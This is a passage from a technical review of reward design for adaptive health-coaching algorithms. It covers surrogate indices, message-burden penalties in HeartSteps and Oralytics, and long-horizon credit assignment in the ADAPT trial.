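The weights describe people who used the old coach. In the past data, people who exercised in four contexts had probably worked out for themselves how to fit exercise into an irregular week. A coach rewarded by the index could learn to suggest a different park every day. If that adds two contexts, the forecast rises by 12 minutes, but if each suggested context adds only 1 minute to later activity, the real gain is 2 minutes.

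The designers can correct the weights by refitting the model on people coached under the new policy. But those people's six-month outcomes arrive about five months after their week 4 measures, and by then the policy may have changed again. Meanwhile, the designers can at least check whether the early measures are still within the range of the past data. If the average user now exercises in six contexts and hardly any past user did, the forecast is an extrapolation.

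Yang and colleagues faced this too. They found some evidence that the relation between people's characteristics and their outcomes had changed between two experiments about a year apart. They trained the next policy on only the second experiment, partly for that reason and partly because the experiments had just one offer in common.

### Discounts at The Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount to stop them cancelling. In August 2018, they randomly chose 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, with higher probabilities for those who seemed more likely to leave, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The early measures were the revenue from each subscriber and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. After 18 months, the researchers could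 compare three kinds of policy using actual revenue.

| Policy trained on | Result, by actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index, using 2 to 6 months of data | Significantly better than giving nobody a discount |
| Surrogate index, using 1 month of data | Not significantly better than giving nobody a discount |
| Short-term revenue over 1 to 6 months | Not significantly better than giving nobody a discount |
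| True 18-month revenue | Better than the six-month index policy by $8 per subscriber (95% CI −$5 to $24) |

The paper's abstract says that the index outperformed short-term revenue, but the tests are only indirect evidence for this, because they compare each policy with giving no discounts, not with the other policy. There is still good reason to expect a difference. A discount lowers revenue immediately and brings in more only if the subscriber stays, so short-term revenue makes useful discounts look bad.

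The index policy and the policy trained on the true outcome agreed on 72% of subscribers, and the $8 gap between them could be due to chance. But the true gap could also be as large as $24, which isn't negligible for a policy with a forecast gain of $40 per subscriber over three years.

One month of data wasn't enough because the discount was still running, so nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. Similarly, a coaching index that stops at week 4 of a 12-week programme can't capture how people react when the coaching ends.

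In the second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, the researchers tried six offers. The resulting policy would give about a quarter of subscribers only a thank-you email and almost nobody the larger discounts. Using the index, the researchers estimated that the policy would gain $30 per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $12 to $50). This is a forecast, since three years had not passed.

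### What 95% agreement means at Netflix

The most extensive test is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 1,098 test arms from 200 Netflix experiments and found the 95% agreement between decisions at two weeks and at two months. It forecast each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 daily values of the same outcome, then checked whether the forecast led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

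About 79% of the arms showed no significant difference at 63 days, so someone who called every change useless without looking at any data would have agreed with the 63-day result 79% of the time. The other figures are more informative. The index identified 65% of the changes that were significantly positive at 63 days, and 79% of the changes it recommended launching were significantly positive at 63 days. For every 100 changes worth launching, a team relying on the index would launch 65, along with about 17 that weren't significantly positive. The index never recommended a change that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

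Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable. A team that finds 65% of them needs about 54% more experiments to find as many as before, and shortening each experiment from two months to two weeks lets it run up to four times as many. This works for a company with a huge supply of users and ideas. A coaching team that can recruit 200 people a year cannot run four times as many trials, so it would be less able to make up for the improvements it missed.

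The study is also limited because the first 14 days make up 22% of the outcome being forecast, and all the experiments concerned algorithms for personalising recommendations.

### An earlier version in a recommender

Before this, a team at Google had put behavioural surrogates into the reward of a live system. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied 2 million infrequent visitors to a large content platform, of whom only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months. They trained a model to predict which visitors would become frequent, and picked the two behaviours that predicted this most consistently, which were the diversity of topics a person consumed and how soon the person returned to the homepage.

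They did not build a forecast with fitted weights. They multiplied the existing reward by a factor that depended on the surrogate. For diversity $D$, measured over two weeks with and without the newly consumed item, the reward became

$$R = R_{\text{original}} \times \exp\left[5\,(D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}})\right].$$

An item that raised diversity by 0.05 earned 28% more than before, while an item nobody consumed still earned nothing.

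In live experiments, both changes increased visits compared with the old recommender. This is encouraging because the researchers chose the behaviours from logs, and the experiments could have shown them to be useless. But the diversity experiment used a proxy for long-term visiting. Choosing behaviours this way also still requires a live experiment because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a measure can predict who will stay without showing which action makes people stay.

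### A simple rival that is hard to beat

Before building an index, the designers should try the simplest alternative, measuring the target itself early. If the target is active minutes at six months, they could use active minutes in week 4, perhaps multiplied by a factor to account for fading. The platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that an early measure of the target is often hard to improve on.

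One reason is that early activity combines the effects of everything the coach has done so far, whether through habit, enjoyment or planning. Nobody has to estimate a weight for each one, so there are no weights for confounding to distort. On platforms, the long-term outcome is also often an average that includes the early days. And the experts mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, and a forecast with the right sign can do that even if its size is badly wrong. In the job-training data, the plain early effect was nearly twice the true one, but it would still have led to the correct decision to run the programme.

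The experts listed exceptions, and some apply to coaching. The plain version works poorly if the target has no obvious early form, if it is a rare event, or if the product is new or radically different. For example, "still exercising three months after the coach has gone" has no early form while the coach is running. A designer with that target could measure activity during two weeks without messages and use it as the baseline an index has to beat.

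The experts also preferred simple indices because colleagues trust them more. If the forecast in the three-measure example drops by 5 minutes, a designer can trace the drop to enjoyment. In a complicated model with 200 measures, there may be no way to tell whether the coach got worse or a sensor changed.

### Learning the weights from experiments

The weights in the coaching example come from observation, so part of the 12 minutes per unprompted session may be due to motivation. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that weights learned from past experiments are better when a team can get them. Each past experiment shows how much a change moved both the early measure and the late outcome. Because participants received the change at random, motivation shouldn't differ systematically between the groups.

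Fitting a line to the late effects against the early effects of all past experiments, the obvious method, gives misleading results if most of the effects are small. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help. In any one experiment, chance puts slightly more motivated people in one arm. That arm then has more walks in week 4 and more activity at six months, even if the coach had no effect. The errors in the early and late effects are therefore correlated, which looks like a relation between the effects themselves.

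Take the walking coach for which a walk was associated with 8 minutes of later activity but caused only 4. Let $V_{\text{true}}$ be the variance of the real effects on walks across experiments, and $V_{\text{chance}}$ the variance due to chance. The fitted slope tends towards

$$\frac{4\,V_{\text{true}} + 8\,V_{\text{chance}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the slope is 6. If the changes had almost no effect, the slope is close to 8, and the team's dozens of experiments have only reproduced the confounded figure. A team can check for this by shuffling the treatment labels at random. Shuffling makes the true effects zero, so any relation that remains is due to chance errors.

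Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, remove the bias by splitting. They randomly divide the people in each arm into two halves, whose chance errors are unrelated. If $s_{j1}$ and $s_{j2}$ are the early effects in the two halves of experiment $j$, and $y_{j2}$ is the late effect in the second half, a simple version of the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_j s_{j1}\,y_{j2}}{\sum_j s_{j1}\,s_{j2}}.$$

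The errors average out in both sums, leaving the 4 minutes a walk really adds. Other remedies include running larger experiments and using only the experiments with the strongest effects, though these may be unusual.

Splitting doesn't help with a harm that no early measure reflects. It also requires at least as many experiments as there are measures in the index, and far more when effects are small, which rules it out for most health coaches.

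### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A forecast varies less between people than the outcome does, because it leaves out everything the early measures can't predict. Suppose active minutes at six months have a standard deviation of 80 and the index explains 20% of the variance. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 36. With 200 people in each arm, an estimated gain of 8 minutes has these 95% confidence intervals:

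| Based on | Standard error | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 3.6 | 1 to 15 |
| Actual outcomes | 8.0 | −8 to 24 |

The extra precision is real if the surrogacy and comparability conditions hold, because the forecast discards variation that has nothing to do with the treatment. The interval should still be slightly wider to allow for errors in the estimated weights. If the conditions fail, the interval is narrow but centred on the wrong value. This problem is worst for an index that predicts badly, because its estimate looks even more precise. An index that explained only 5% of the variance would have a standard error of 1.8 minutes. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise forecast that later turns out to be wrong can greatly damage trust.

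### Hidden causes, noisy measures and coaching that continues

Newer methods each relax one of the assumptions. Hung and Chen's proximal method deals with a hidden cause, such as motivation, by using two indirect measurements of it. The first must not affect, or be affected by, the coach or the early measures. For an exercise coach, it might be how regularly the person attended a class years earlier. The second must not affect the late outcome once the early measures and the hidden cause are fixed. It might be a survey about motivation in week 4. The method uses the second measurement to work out how to combine the first with the early measures so that motivation no longer distorts the forecast. Simply adding both measurements to the regression would leave some bias, because neither measures motivation exactly.

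In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, an alternative to the ordinary surrogate index came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. It still assumes that the coach affects lasting behaviour only through the early measures. Its conditions may also be hard to meet in coaching, because answering questions about motivation might itself encourage someone to exercise.

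Random noise causes a different bias. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that the treatment works through an unobserved state, such as how committed someone is, and that designers see only noisy signs of it. Noise makes the index underestimate the effect. With $k$ equally good measures and independent errors, the index recovers this fraction of it:

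$$\frac{k\,\sigma_S^2}{k\,\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the true state and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the noise in each measure. If the noise variance is four times that of the state, one measure recovers 20% of the effect, four recover 50% and 16 recover 80%. Lal and colleagues therefore advise against keeping only the few measures that correlate best with the outcome. They recommend ridge regression, which keeps all of them but shrinks their weights. The gain depends on the errors being independent. Sixteen questions that a loyal user answers generously all contain the same error, and averaging them won't remove it.

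For coaching that continues, Tran and colleagues use the short experiment instead of the past data to learn how people change from one period to the next, with and without the coach. They then project both groups forward. In an invented example, half the users are active at the start. Each week, 20% of inactive people become active whether or not they have a coach. Among active people, 90% stay active with the coach and 85% without it.

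| Share of users active | With coach | Without coach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 62.7% | 55.9% | 6.8 points |
| Week 26, coach continues | 66.7% | 57.1% | 9.5 points |
| Week 26, coach stops after week 4 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 0 points |

An index fitted to people without a coach would predict the result in the last row, because in the past data any early lead disappears within weeks. The projection gives the result in the middle row, which is correct if the coach stays. But it assumes the 90% figure will hold for six months. If people tire of the messages and the figure falls to 85%, the projected lead disappears too. To account for this, the designers would have to include fatigue in the description of each person's state, and a four-week experiment may be too short to show much fatigue.

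### With only one or two long trials

The tests above concern job training, newspaper subscriptions, streaming and recommendations. A coaching team can borrow their methods, but the weights have to come from data on people trying to exercise or take their medicine. Most teams will have one or two long trials to work with.

A single trial can test weights the team already has, although it can't supply experimental weights for three measures. The team writes down the index and its forecast before the late outcomes arrive, then compares the forecast with the result in the same people. With 200 people in each arm and the variances used earlier, the difference between forecast and result has a standard error of about 7 minutes. The team would reliably detect a forecast error of 20 minutes but could easily miss one of 8 minutes. With 800 people in each arm, the standard error falls to about 3.6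 minutes.

The team could also use the trial to estimate how much of an early effect lasts. If a gain of 20 minutes in week 4 becomes 8 minutes at six months, the conversion factor is 0.4. With 200 people in each arm, though, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about −0.4 to 1.2, even if the early gain is known exactly. The trial would therefore give little support for multiplying every later result by 0.4.

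If the team separately randomises reminders, planning practice and feedback among the same participants, one trial gives three pairs of early and late effects, each based on the full sample. Including a version that looks bad early on also helps. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms usually stop such versions, so they have much less evidence on whether a negative forecast is right. The changes tested should also resemble those the team expects to make later.

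With so little data, activity during a fortnight without messages is probably a safer reward than a fitted index with many measures. The team can add unprompted sessions or enjoyment if the long trial shows that they improve the forecast. If there is money for a second long trial, it would be most useful to follow people coached by the policy trained on this reward.

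## Charging the reward for burden and habituation

Neither half-hour step counts nor a week 4 forecast can show which messages made people tired of the coach. Some designers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward each time the coach sends a message. To choose a sensible penalty, they need to know why messages stop working.

### Four explanations for a shrinking effect

Burden is the effort, interruption or annoyance that coaching imposes. It shows up when people mute notifications, delete the app or leave the study. Habituation means that people respond less to a message because it has been repeated, even though they still receive it and may not mind it.

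A drop in response can also have two explanations less worrying than burden or habituation. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note that people may respond less because they no longer need a prompt to brush well. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that messages often came at the wrong time in the same toothbrushing trial. A week without messages would help to tell the four explanations apart.

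| Explanation | What the log shows | Likely result of a quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Muted notifications, dropout | Fewer new losses, but people who muted the app mostly stay muted |
| Habituation | Messages arrive but their effect shrinks | The next messages work better |
| No longer needing prompts | The effect shrinks while behaviour stays good | Behaviour stays good |
| Bad timing | The behaviour often comes before the message | The next messages work no better |

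Burden and habituation also call for different charges. Suppose a message adds 20 seconds of brushing for someone who hasn't had one lately. Each message weakens the person's response by 10%, and by the next decision the response regains 5% of what it has lost. If the coach sends a message at a fraction $p$ of decisions, the response settles at about $1/(1+2p)$ of its original strength.

| Share of decisions with a message | Seconds added per message | Total over 140 decisions | Total if each message has a 2% chance of making the person mute the app |
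|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3 | 467 | 336 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 700 | 378 |
| 100% | 6.7 | 933 | 314 |

With habituation alone, the coach does best by sending a message every time, even though each one has only a third of its original effect. Sending half as many is better only once messages can drive people away. So a designer can't conclude from a shrinking effect alone that the coach sends too many messages. The answer would be different if people's response collapsed after too many messages instead of declining smoothly. It's hard to know which is closer to the truth without an experiment that varies how many messages people get.

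### How HeartSteps charged for recent messages

The first HeartSteps study sent a walking suggestion with a probability of 0.3 at each of five times a day. By day 29, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on half-hour step counts. The study had only 37 people, so the effect may not have been zero. But Liao and colleagues describe the evidence for a decline as strong, and their analysis found that after a run of recent suggestions, new ones seemed to work less well and later step counts were lower.

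They therefore gave the next version of the algorithm a dose variable, $X$, which summarises recent suggestions:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbf{1}\{\text{any suggestion since the last decision}\}.$$

If the dose is 4 and the coach sends a suggestion, the dose becomes 4.8. If it sends nothing, the dose falls to 3.8. At this rate of decay, a suggestion has half its weight after 13 or 14 decisions, or a little under three days. The dose also includes messages that tell people to get up after sitting for a while, because those burden the user too.

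The algorithm then estimates how much a suggestion now would reduce later rewards. Let $H(x,1)$ be the expected total of discounted later rewards if the coach sends a suggestion at dose $x$, and $H(x,0)$ the total if it doesn't. The charge is

$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,H(x,0) - \gamma\,H(x,1).$$

The coach favours a suggestion when its estimated effect on the next half-hour exceeds $\eta(x)$. To estimate $H$ from noisy data, Liao and colleagues used a deliberately simple Markov decision process in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dose. Everything else in the model, such as the person's location and the temperature, varies at random whatever the coach does. Each night, the algorithm recalculates the charge from the person's own data and averages it with an estimate from the first study.

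In simulations based on the first study's 37 participants, this algorithm earned more total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of them. The charge may explain only part of the gain, because the new algorithm also modelled step counts more robustly. The best discount factor was 0.9 in all three rounds of simulation, which gives the algorithm a planning horizon of about ten decisions, or only two days.

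The pilot of the second study exposed two weaknesses. One participant responded very well to suggestions until about 10 July, when the effect began to shrink, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer until 16 July. For another participant, the estimated effect of suggestions fell below zero, yet the coach kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues concluded that the charge needed to react faster and that the coach should send fewer suggestions when it has little evidence of a benefit.

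A dose variable of this kind probably can't explain all the fading in the first study either. At a constant sending probability of 0.3, the average dose rises to within 3% of its limit of 6 after two weeks. If suggestions kept losing their effect until the fifth week, something other than recent dose also contributed, perhaps the novelty of the app wearing off. Sending fewer suggestions may do little to prevent that part of the fading.

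### The Oralytics reward

The designers of the toothbrushing coach Oralytics used a simpler charge, which they set out in advance. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, first define brushing quality after a decision as

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180),$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds the person brushed and $P$ the number of seconds they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. The limit of 180 stops the coach from encouraging people to brush for too long.

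The algorithm's reward is $R = Q - C$, where $C$ is the charge. It depends on two weighted averages over the last 14 decisions, or one week:

$$\bar B_t = c\sum_{j=1}^{14}\left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)^{j-1} Q_{t-j}, \qquad \bar A_t = c\sum_{j=1}^{14}\left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)^{j-1} A_{t-j}.$$

$A$ is 1 if the coach sent a message and 0 if it didn't, and $c$ makes the weights add up to 1. $\bar B$ is therefore recent brushing quality, and $\bar A$ is recent dose on a scale from 0 to 1. The latest decision has a weight of about 11% and the oldest about 4%. If the coach sends a message, the charge is

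$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar B > 111\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar A > 0.5\} + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar A > 0.8\},$$

and if it sends nothing, the charge is zero. The first part applies to people who brush well and have had messages at more than about half of recent decisions. The second applies to anybody who has had them at more than about 80%. The team assumed that good brushers would tire of messages sooner. It took the 111 seconds from the median brushing time in an earlier study, and chose the two dose thresholds by judgement. The planned weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ were both 100.

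Suppose a message would raise quality from 100 to 115. Without it, the reward is 100 in every case.

| Person | Recent dose | Charge | Reward with a message | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brusher | 0.6 | 100 | 15 | No message |
| Poor brusher | 0.6 | 0 | 115 | Message |
| Good brusher | 0.85 | 200 | −85 | No message |

The charge is a rough substitute for planning ahead. In a Markov decision process, the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the situation it leads to, implies that the coach should send a message only if

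$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{message}] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{none}] > \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(S') \mid \text{none}] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(S') \mid \text{message}].$$

$S'$ is the person's next state, and $V^*$ is the highest total quality the coach can expect from then on. The left side is the immediate gain from sending the message, and the right side is how much sending it reduces expected later quality. A contextual bandit treats the right side as zero. If its reward includes the charge, the bandit sends a message only when the immediate gain is greater than $C$, so $C$ takes the place of the right side.

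The weights can be read as predicted losses in later brushing quality. A charge of 100 means that one more message is expected to reduce later brushing quality by 100 seconds. If a typical message adds 15 seconds, that loss cancels the effect of about seven later messages.

The substitute is crude because it penalises the coach only for messages sent when someone has already had too many, meaning a dose over 0.5. A message sent at a dose of 0.49 incurs no penalty, even if it pushes the dose over that limit. An algorithm that planned ahead would start withholding messages earlier.

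### Simulated habituation

Trella and colleagues chose the planned weights by simulation. They fitted a model of each person's brushing to data from an earlier study, then ran simulated trials with 72 users and 140 decisions per user. Simulated users became habituated when they exceeded the same limits that trigger the charge. Messages then lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect, depending on the version of the simulation. A week later, users whose recent dose had fallen enough recovered their full response, and the rest lost more of it.

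The researchers tried many pairs of weights and repeated each simulated trial 100 times. A reward with no penalty did worst in all three versions, both for average brushing quality and for quality at the 25th percentile. Stronger habituation generally favoured larger weights, and weights of 100 were a compromise. When messages lost only 20% of their effect, the best value of $\xi_1$ for average quality was zero, because the benefit of extra messages to good brushers outweighed the harm.

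Trella and colleagues assumed habituation instead of measuring it. The earlier study had sent no messages, so its data couldn't show how people respond to them or how that response changes with repetition. The researchers had to choose plausible effects for each simulated person, and they ruled out the possibility that a message makes the next brushing worse. The habituation and the charge also had identical triggers, so the simulation gave the charge its best possible chance. The results show that a bandit with a crude charge can beat a bandit with none if people behave this way, which wasn't certain beforehand, but they can't show that 0.5 and 0.8 are the right limits for real people.

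Trella and colleagues later repeated the exercise with more data and 12 versions of the simulation. Although the simulation was built to make the charge useful, the choice of weights, which sets the size of the charge, changed average quality by only about 1 to 3 seconds, out of roughly 65 to 75.

### The weights that went into the trial

The team deployed Oralytics with weights of 80 and 40 instead of 100 and 100. In a pilot with nine people, those who had recently received more messages brushed for longer, which suggested that no charge was necessary. But the pilot data also implied that sending a message made people brush worse, which the team considered nonsensical, so it didn't trust the first result much either. It reduced both weights to values that still did well in simulation. This seems a reasonable response to weak evidence, though the only real data on habituation in Oralytics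 at that point didn't support any charge.

With the new weights, the three rewards in the example become 35, 115 and −5, and the better choice is the same each time. The size of the weights can still affect what the coach does, because the algorithm makes decisions using a linear model of the average reward, learned from past data. A linear model can't reproduce a charge that jumps at a dose of 0.5 and applies only to good brushers, so it will spread some of the charge to people just below the limits and to poor brushers. A larger weight increases the amount it spreads.

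The team also kept the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, so even someone in the "no message" rows above would get about three a week.

### What the 2023–24 trial learned

Seventy-two of the trial's 79 participants had usable data. Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations to see whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no benefit there, and checked whether the algorithm's estimates in the real trial had moved further than chance would explain.

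| Time | Recent quality | Recent dose | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompts help |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompts don't help |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Apparent benefit, probably due to chance |

The first two rows fit the idea behind the charge, since prompts helped a poor brusher who had received few but not a good brusher who had received many. But the rows differ in all four respects, so they can't show whether the number of prompts made the difference. A good brusher also has less room to improve.

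The charge probably had little influence on the trial. Three-quarters of the recorded doses were at or below about 45%, and three-quarters of the recent quality averages were at or below about 100 seconds. The first part of the charge requires both a dose above 50% and an average above 111 seconds, which must have been uncommon. Gullapalli and colleagues report that the coach sent prompts in 34.3% of all morning and evening windows. At that rate, a dose above 80% would hardly ever occur. The main limit on messages seems to have been the rule that turned estimates into probabilities, which sent a prompt only about 30% of the time when the algorithm expected no benefit. The trial therefore contains little evidence about what happens when people get a lot of messages.

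It did show that many prompts came too late, which a charge can't fix. The coach sent prompts at the usual brushing times people gave when they joined, and those times never changed. Gullapalli and colleagues looked at the 1,808 windows in which a person both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. If half of all prompts come too late and have no effect, an average effect of 15 seconds means that a prompt sent in time adds about 30 seconds.

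Late prompts could easily be mistaken for habituation. If someone starts brushing earlier a few weeks into the study, more of their prompts arrive too late and the measured effect shrinks. An algorithm would respond by sending fewer prompts, when it should send them earlier. Late prompts also interrupt the person without helping, so better timing may reduce burden without reducing the number of messages.

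In the second Oralytics trial, a coin toss determines whether the coach sends each prompt, twice a day for up to 135 days, and the coach learns only when to send it. A model predicts when the person will brush, and the coach sends the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain. Among the first 20 people to finish, the adaptive time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the windows with brushing, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given. These figures don't measure whether people brush better.

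The coin toss should also help researchers measure habituation properly. Chance alone will determine how many prompts someone has had in the past week, so researchers can compare the effect of the next prompt after a week with many prompts and after a week with few. About half the decisions should come at a dose above 0.5, but doses above 0.8 will be rare, so the data will provide less evidence about the higher limit.

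### Alternatives to a fixed charge

A hard cap is the simplest alternative. The designer might allow seven messages a week, so that a mistaken algorithm can't flood anyone's phone. But a cap alone doesn't make a bandit save its messages for when they help most. If every message has some positive effect and the coach decides twice a day, it will use all seven between Monday morning and Thursday morning. Adding a small charge for each message under the cap would leave some for the weekend. The same cap also applies to someone who ignores every message and someone who relies on them.

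**An engagement state that the coach learns** could adapt to each person, because the coach would estimate how receptive someone is from their recent reactions instead of from the number of messages. Suppose engaged people respond to half their messages and tired people to a tenth, and the coach thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is engaged. After three ignored messages in a row, the probability falls to 41%, and after five to 17%. If the person had responded to the fourth, it would have risen to 77%. A coach like this might have detected the change in the HeartSteps participant sooner than one that relied on the dose variable.

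A small trial makes it hard to learn those response rates and how each message changes engagement. Trella and colleagues decided against a full Markov decision process for Oralytics because 140 noisy decisions per person seemed too few to estimate how people move between states. Pooling everyone's data would help if people tire in similar ways. Gao and colleagues' survey algorithm also estimates a hidden state, but so far only in simulation.

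A drop in engagement is ambiguous too. People may stop opening an app because they are tired of it or, as the LowSalt4Life 2 team expected, because they no longer need it. The coach would go quiet whichever reason it inferred. That would do no harm to someone who no longer needs the app, but somebody should check whether a person who is tired of it needs a different kind of help.

**Users could set the message frequency themselves.** They know things that logs don't record, such as a newborn baby or a boss who dislikes phones in meetings. The main risk is asking them only once. People in the Oralytics trial presumably tried to give accurate brushing times when they joined, but the times they gave fell within the three hours before brushing in only 42.5% of the windows with brushing. Users may be no better at predicting how many messages they will want in week 8. A "fewer of these" button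 on each message would let them change their minds. The coach could treat the user's choice as an upper limit and still learn when to send messages within it. Some people who would benefit from frequent prompts will choose very few, but a designer probably has to accept that, because people who are sent more than they want will often mute the app.

### When the charge is too high

The Oralytics charge could make the coach send too few messages to people who need prompts in order to brush at all. This mistake may go unnoticed, whereas sending too many messages draws complaints. In the trial, people didn't brush, or scored zero, at about 48% of decisions, and otherwise they averaged about 131 seconds. A prompt that raises the chance of brushing by 20 percentage points therefore adds about 26 seconds to the expected score. That is a large effect for a notification, but even the reduced charge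 of 40 would outweigh it once the dose passed 0.8.

The charge on good brushers has a stranger flaw, which is that it treats good brushing as a sign that someone can do without prompts, even when the prompts are the reason for it. Suppose someone scores 130 with a prompt and 60 without one. If the coach prompts them at 80% of decisions, they average 116 and count as a good brusher. The charge of 80 is then greater than the 70 seconds that a prompt adds, so the coach cuts back. Their brushing gets worse until they no longer count as a good brusher, and then the charge disappears and the prompts return.

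A designer can guard against this by judging the coach on brushing quality alone, as Trella and colleagues did in their simulations. If the total includes the charge, a coach can improve its score by sending less. The minimum probability of 20% also helps, because it ensures that a few messages go to people the algorithm would otherwise stop messaging. Since chance decides who gets them, the designer can check whether messages still work at high doses. If they add 26 seconds and few people mute the app afterwards, the charge is too high.

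Averages could hide the people this affects, so the designer should run the same check separately for those who brush least. Oralytics also had automatic alarms that emailed the research team when someone received too many messages, or fewer than a minimum number in a week.

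## Assigning credit when the outcome arrives weeks later

The designers of Oralytics chose the size of the penalty that stands in for a message's later effects. An algorithm that plans in a Markov decision process tries to learn those effects from data, so it has to work out which of many earlier decisions raised or lowered a much later outcome. This problem, called credit assignment, is hard enough that the algorithm can easily do worse than a bandit when there are few people and the outcomes are noisy.

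### How far ahead to look

Gazi and colleagues treat a contextual bandit as a decision process that ends after one step, so the choice between a bandit and a longer plan is a matter of how far ahead the algorithm looks. The discount factor sets this, and can be read as the chance that the process continues after each step. With a factor of 0.9 a week, an algorithm plans as if coaching had a 10% chance of ending every week. An outcome 26 weeks away then counts for only $0.9^{26}$, or about 6%, of its value, because that is the assumed chance that coaching is still running.

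The planning horizon depends as much on how often the discount factor is applied as on its value. HeartSteps applied a factor of 0.9 to each of five decisions a day, which gave a planning horizon of about two days. Applied once a week, the same factor would give a horizon of about ten weeks.

Looking further ahead adds noise. Suppose a week of well-chosen suggestions raises the next weekly score by 1 point, and each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm adds up the discounted scores that follow. The table gives the total effect divided by the total noise.

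| Weekly discount factor | Weeks ahead | Effect lasts one week | 90% of the effect carries over each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bandit) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

If effects vanish within a week, planning ten weeks ahead only adds noise that makes them harder to detect, and the algorithm needs about five times as much data as the bandit. If effects persist, planning further ahead is worth the added noise, up to a point. Algorithms used in practice reduce the noise by replacing the raw scores for later weeks with estimated values, but those estimates can be wrong.

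Gazi and colleagues therefore describe a low discount factor as a deliberate bias that makes learning more stable. They also report that lowering it is equivalent to assuming in advance that every next situation is equally likely, whatever the coach does. That assumption fits poorly with a coach meant to change next month's situation.

Another way to plan with little data is to start from a simple model of the person. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) notes that online methods in robotics need thousands of interactions, while a coach gets tens to hundreds. Its model places the person on a chain of steps towards a goal, such as a recovered shoulder. Each exercise session has a burden, the goal has a value, and the person has a discount factor separate from the algorithm's.

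Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10, each of the five sessions needed subtracts 1, and giving up is worth nothing. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per session values carrying on at about +1.8, so they continue. With a factor of 0.5, the value is about −1.6, so they give up. The coach could help by making the goal feel closer or the sessions less unpleasant, and the model has few enough unknowns for the coach to learn which would help. Nofshin and colleagues tested this on simulated people, including some more complicated than the model. The model assumes that people plan consistently given how impatient they are and how unpleasant they find the sessions, which is a strong assumption about someone deciding whether to do shoulder exercises.

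### ADAPT and its causal diagram

The ADAPT trial, which was due to start in autumn 2026, is the most fully documented attempt to train an exercise coach on a slow reward. Liu and colleagues plan to enrol 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, and the learning algorithm will choose activity suggestions for about half of them. The reward comes from 12 questions about how exercise feels, each answered from 1 to 7. They chose this measure because people who feel better about being active tend to be more active later.

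The weekly survey comes on Sunday evening, after the week's 12 decisions. To connect the decisions to the survey, experts drew a causal diagram with arrows showing which variables they think affect others. A suggestion can affect the survey score by two paths.

- **Benefit:** the suggestion leads to more steps in the next four hours and makes the person expect the next activity to feel better. Both raise that week's score.
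- **Burden:** the suggestion makes the person less inclined to open the app, wear the Fitbit or answer the daily check-in. They come to find the app less useful, so steps and expectations suffer the following week, and the score falls a week later than it would by the benefit path.

A bandit trained on steps in the next four hours would see part of the benefit and none of the burden.

The designers can also use the diagram to decide which data the algorithm needs to keep. If last month affects next month only through the current score and current perceived usefulness, the algorithm can keep those two estimates and discard most of the earlier record. Gazi and colleagues knew of no deployed online algorithm that had used a causal diagram to learn faster, so ADAPT may be the first.

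The diagram's arrows are assumptions, and so are its missing arrows. For example, a suggestion might make someone feel guilty about a day on the sofa without changing their steps, expectations or use of the app. The diagram has no path from that guilt to the weekly score.

### Estimating scores that nobody reported

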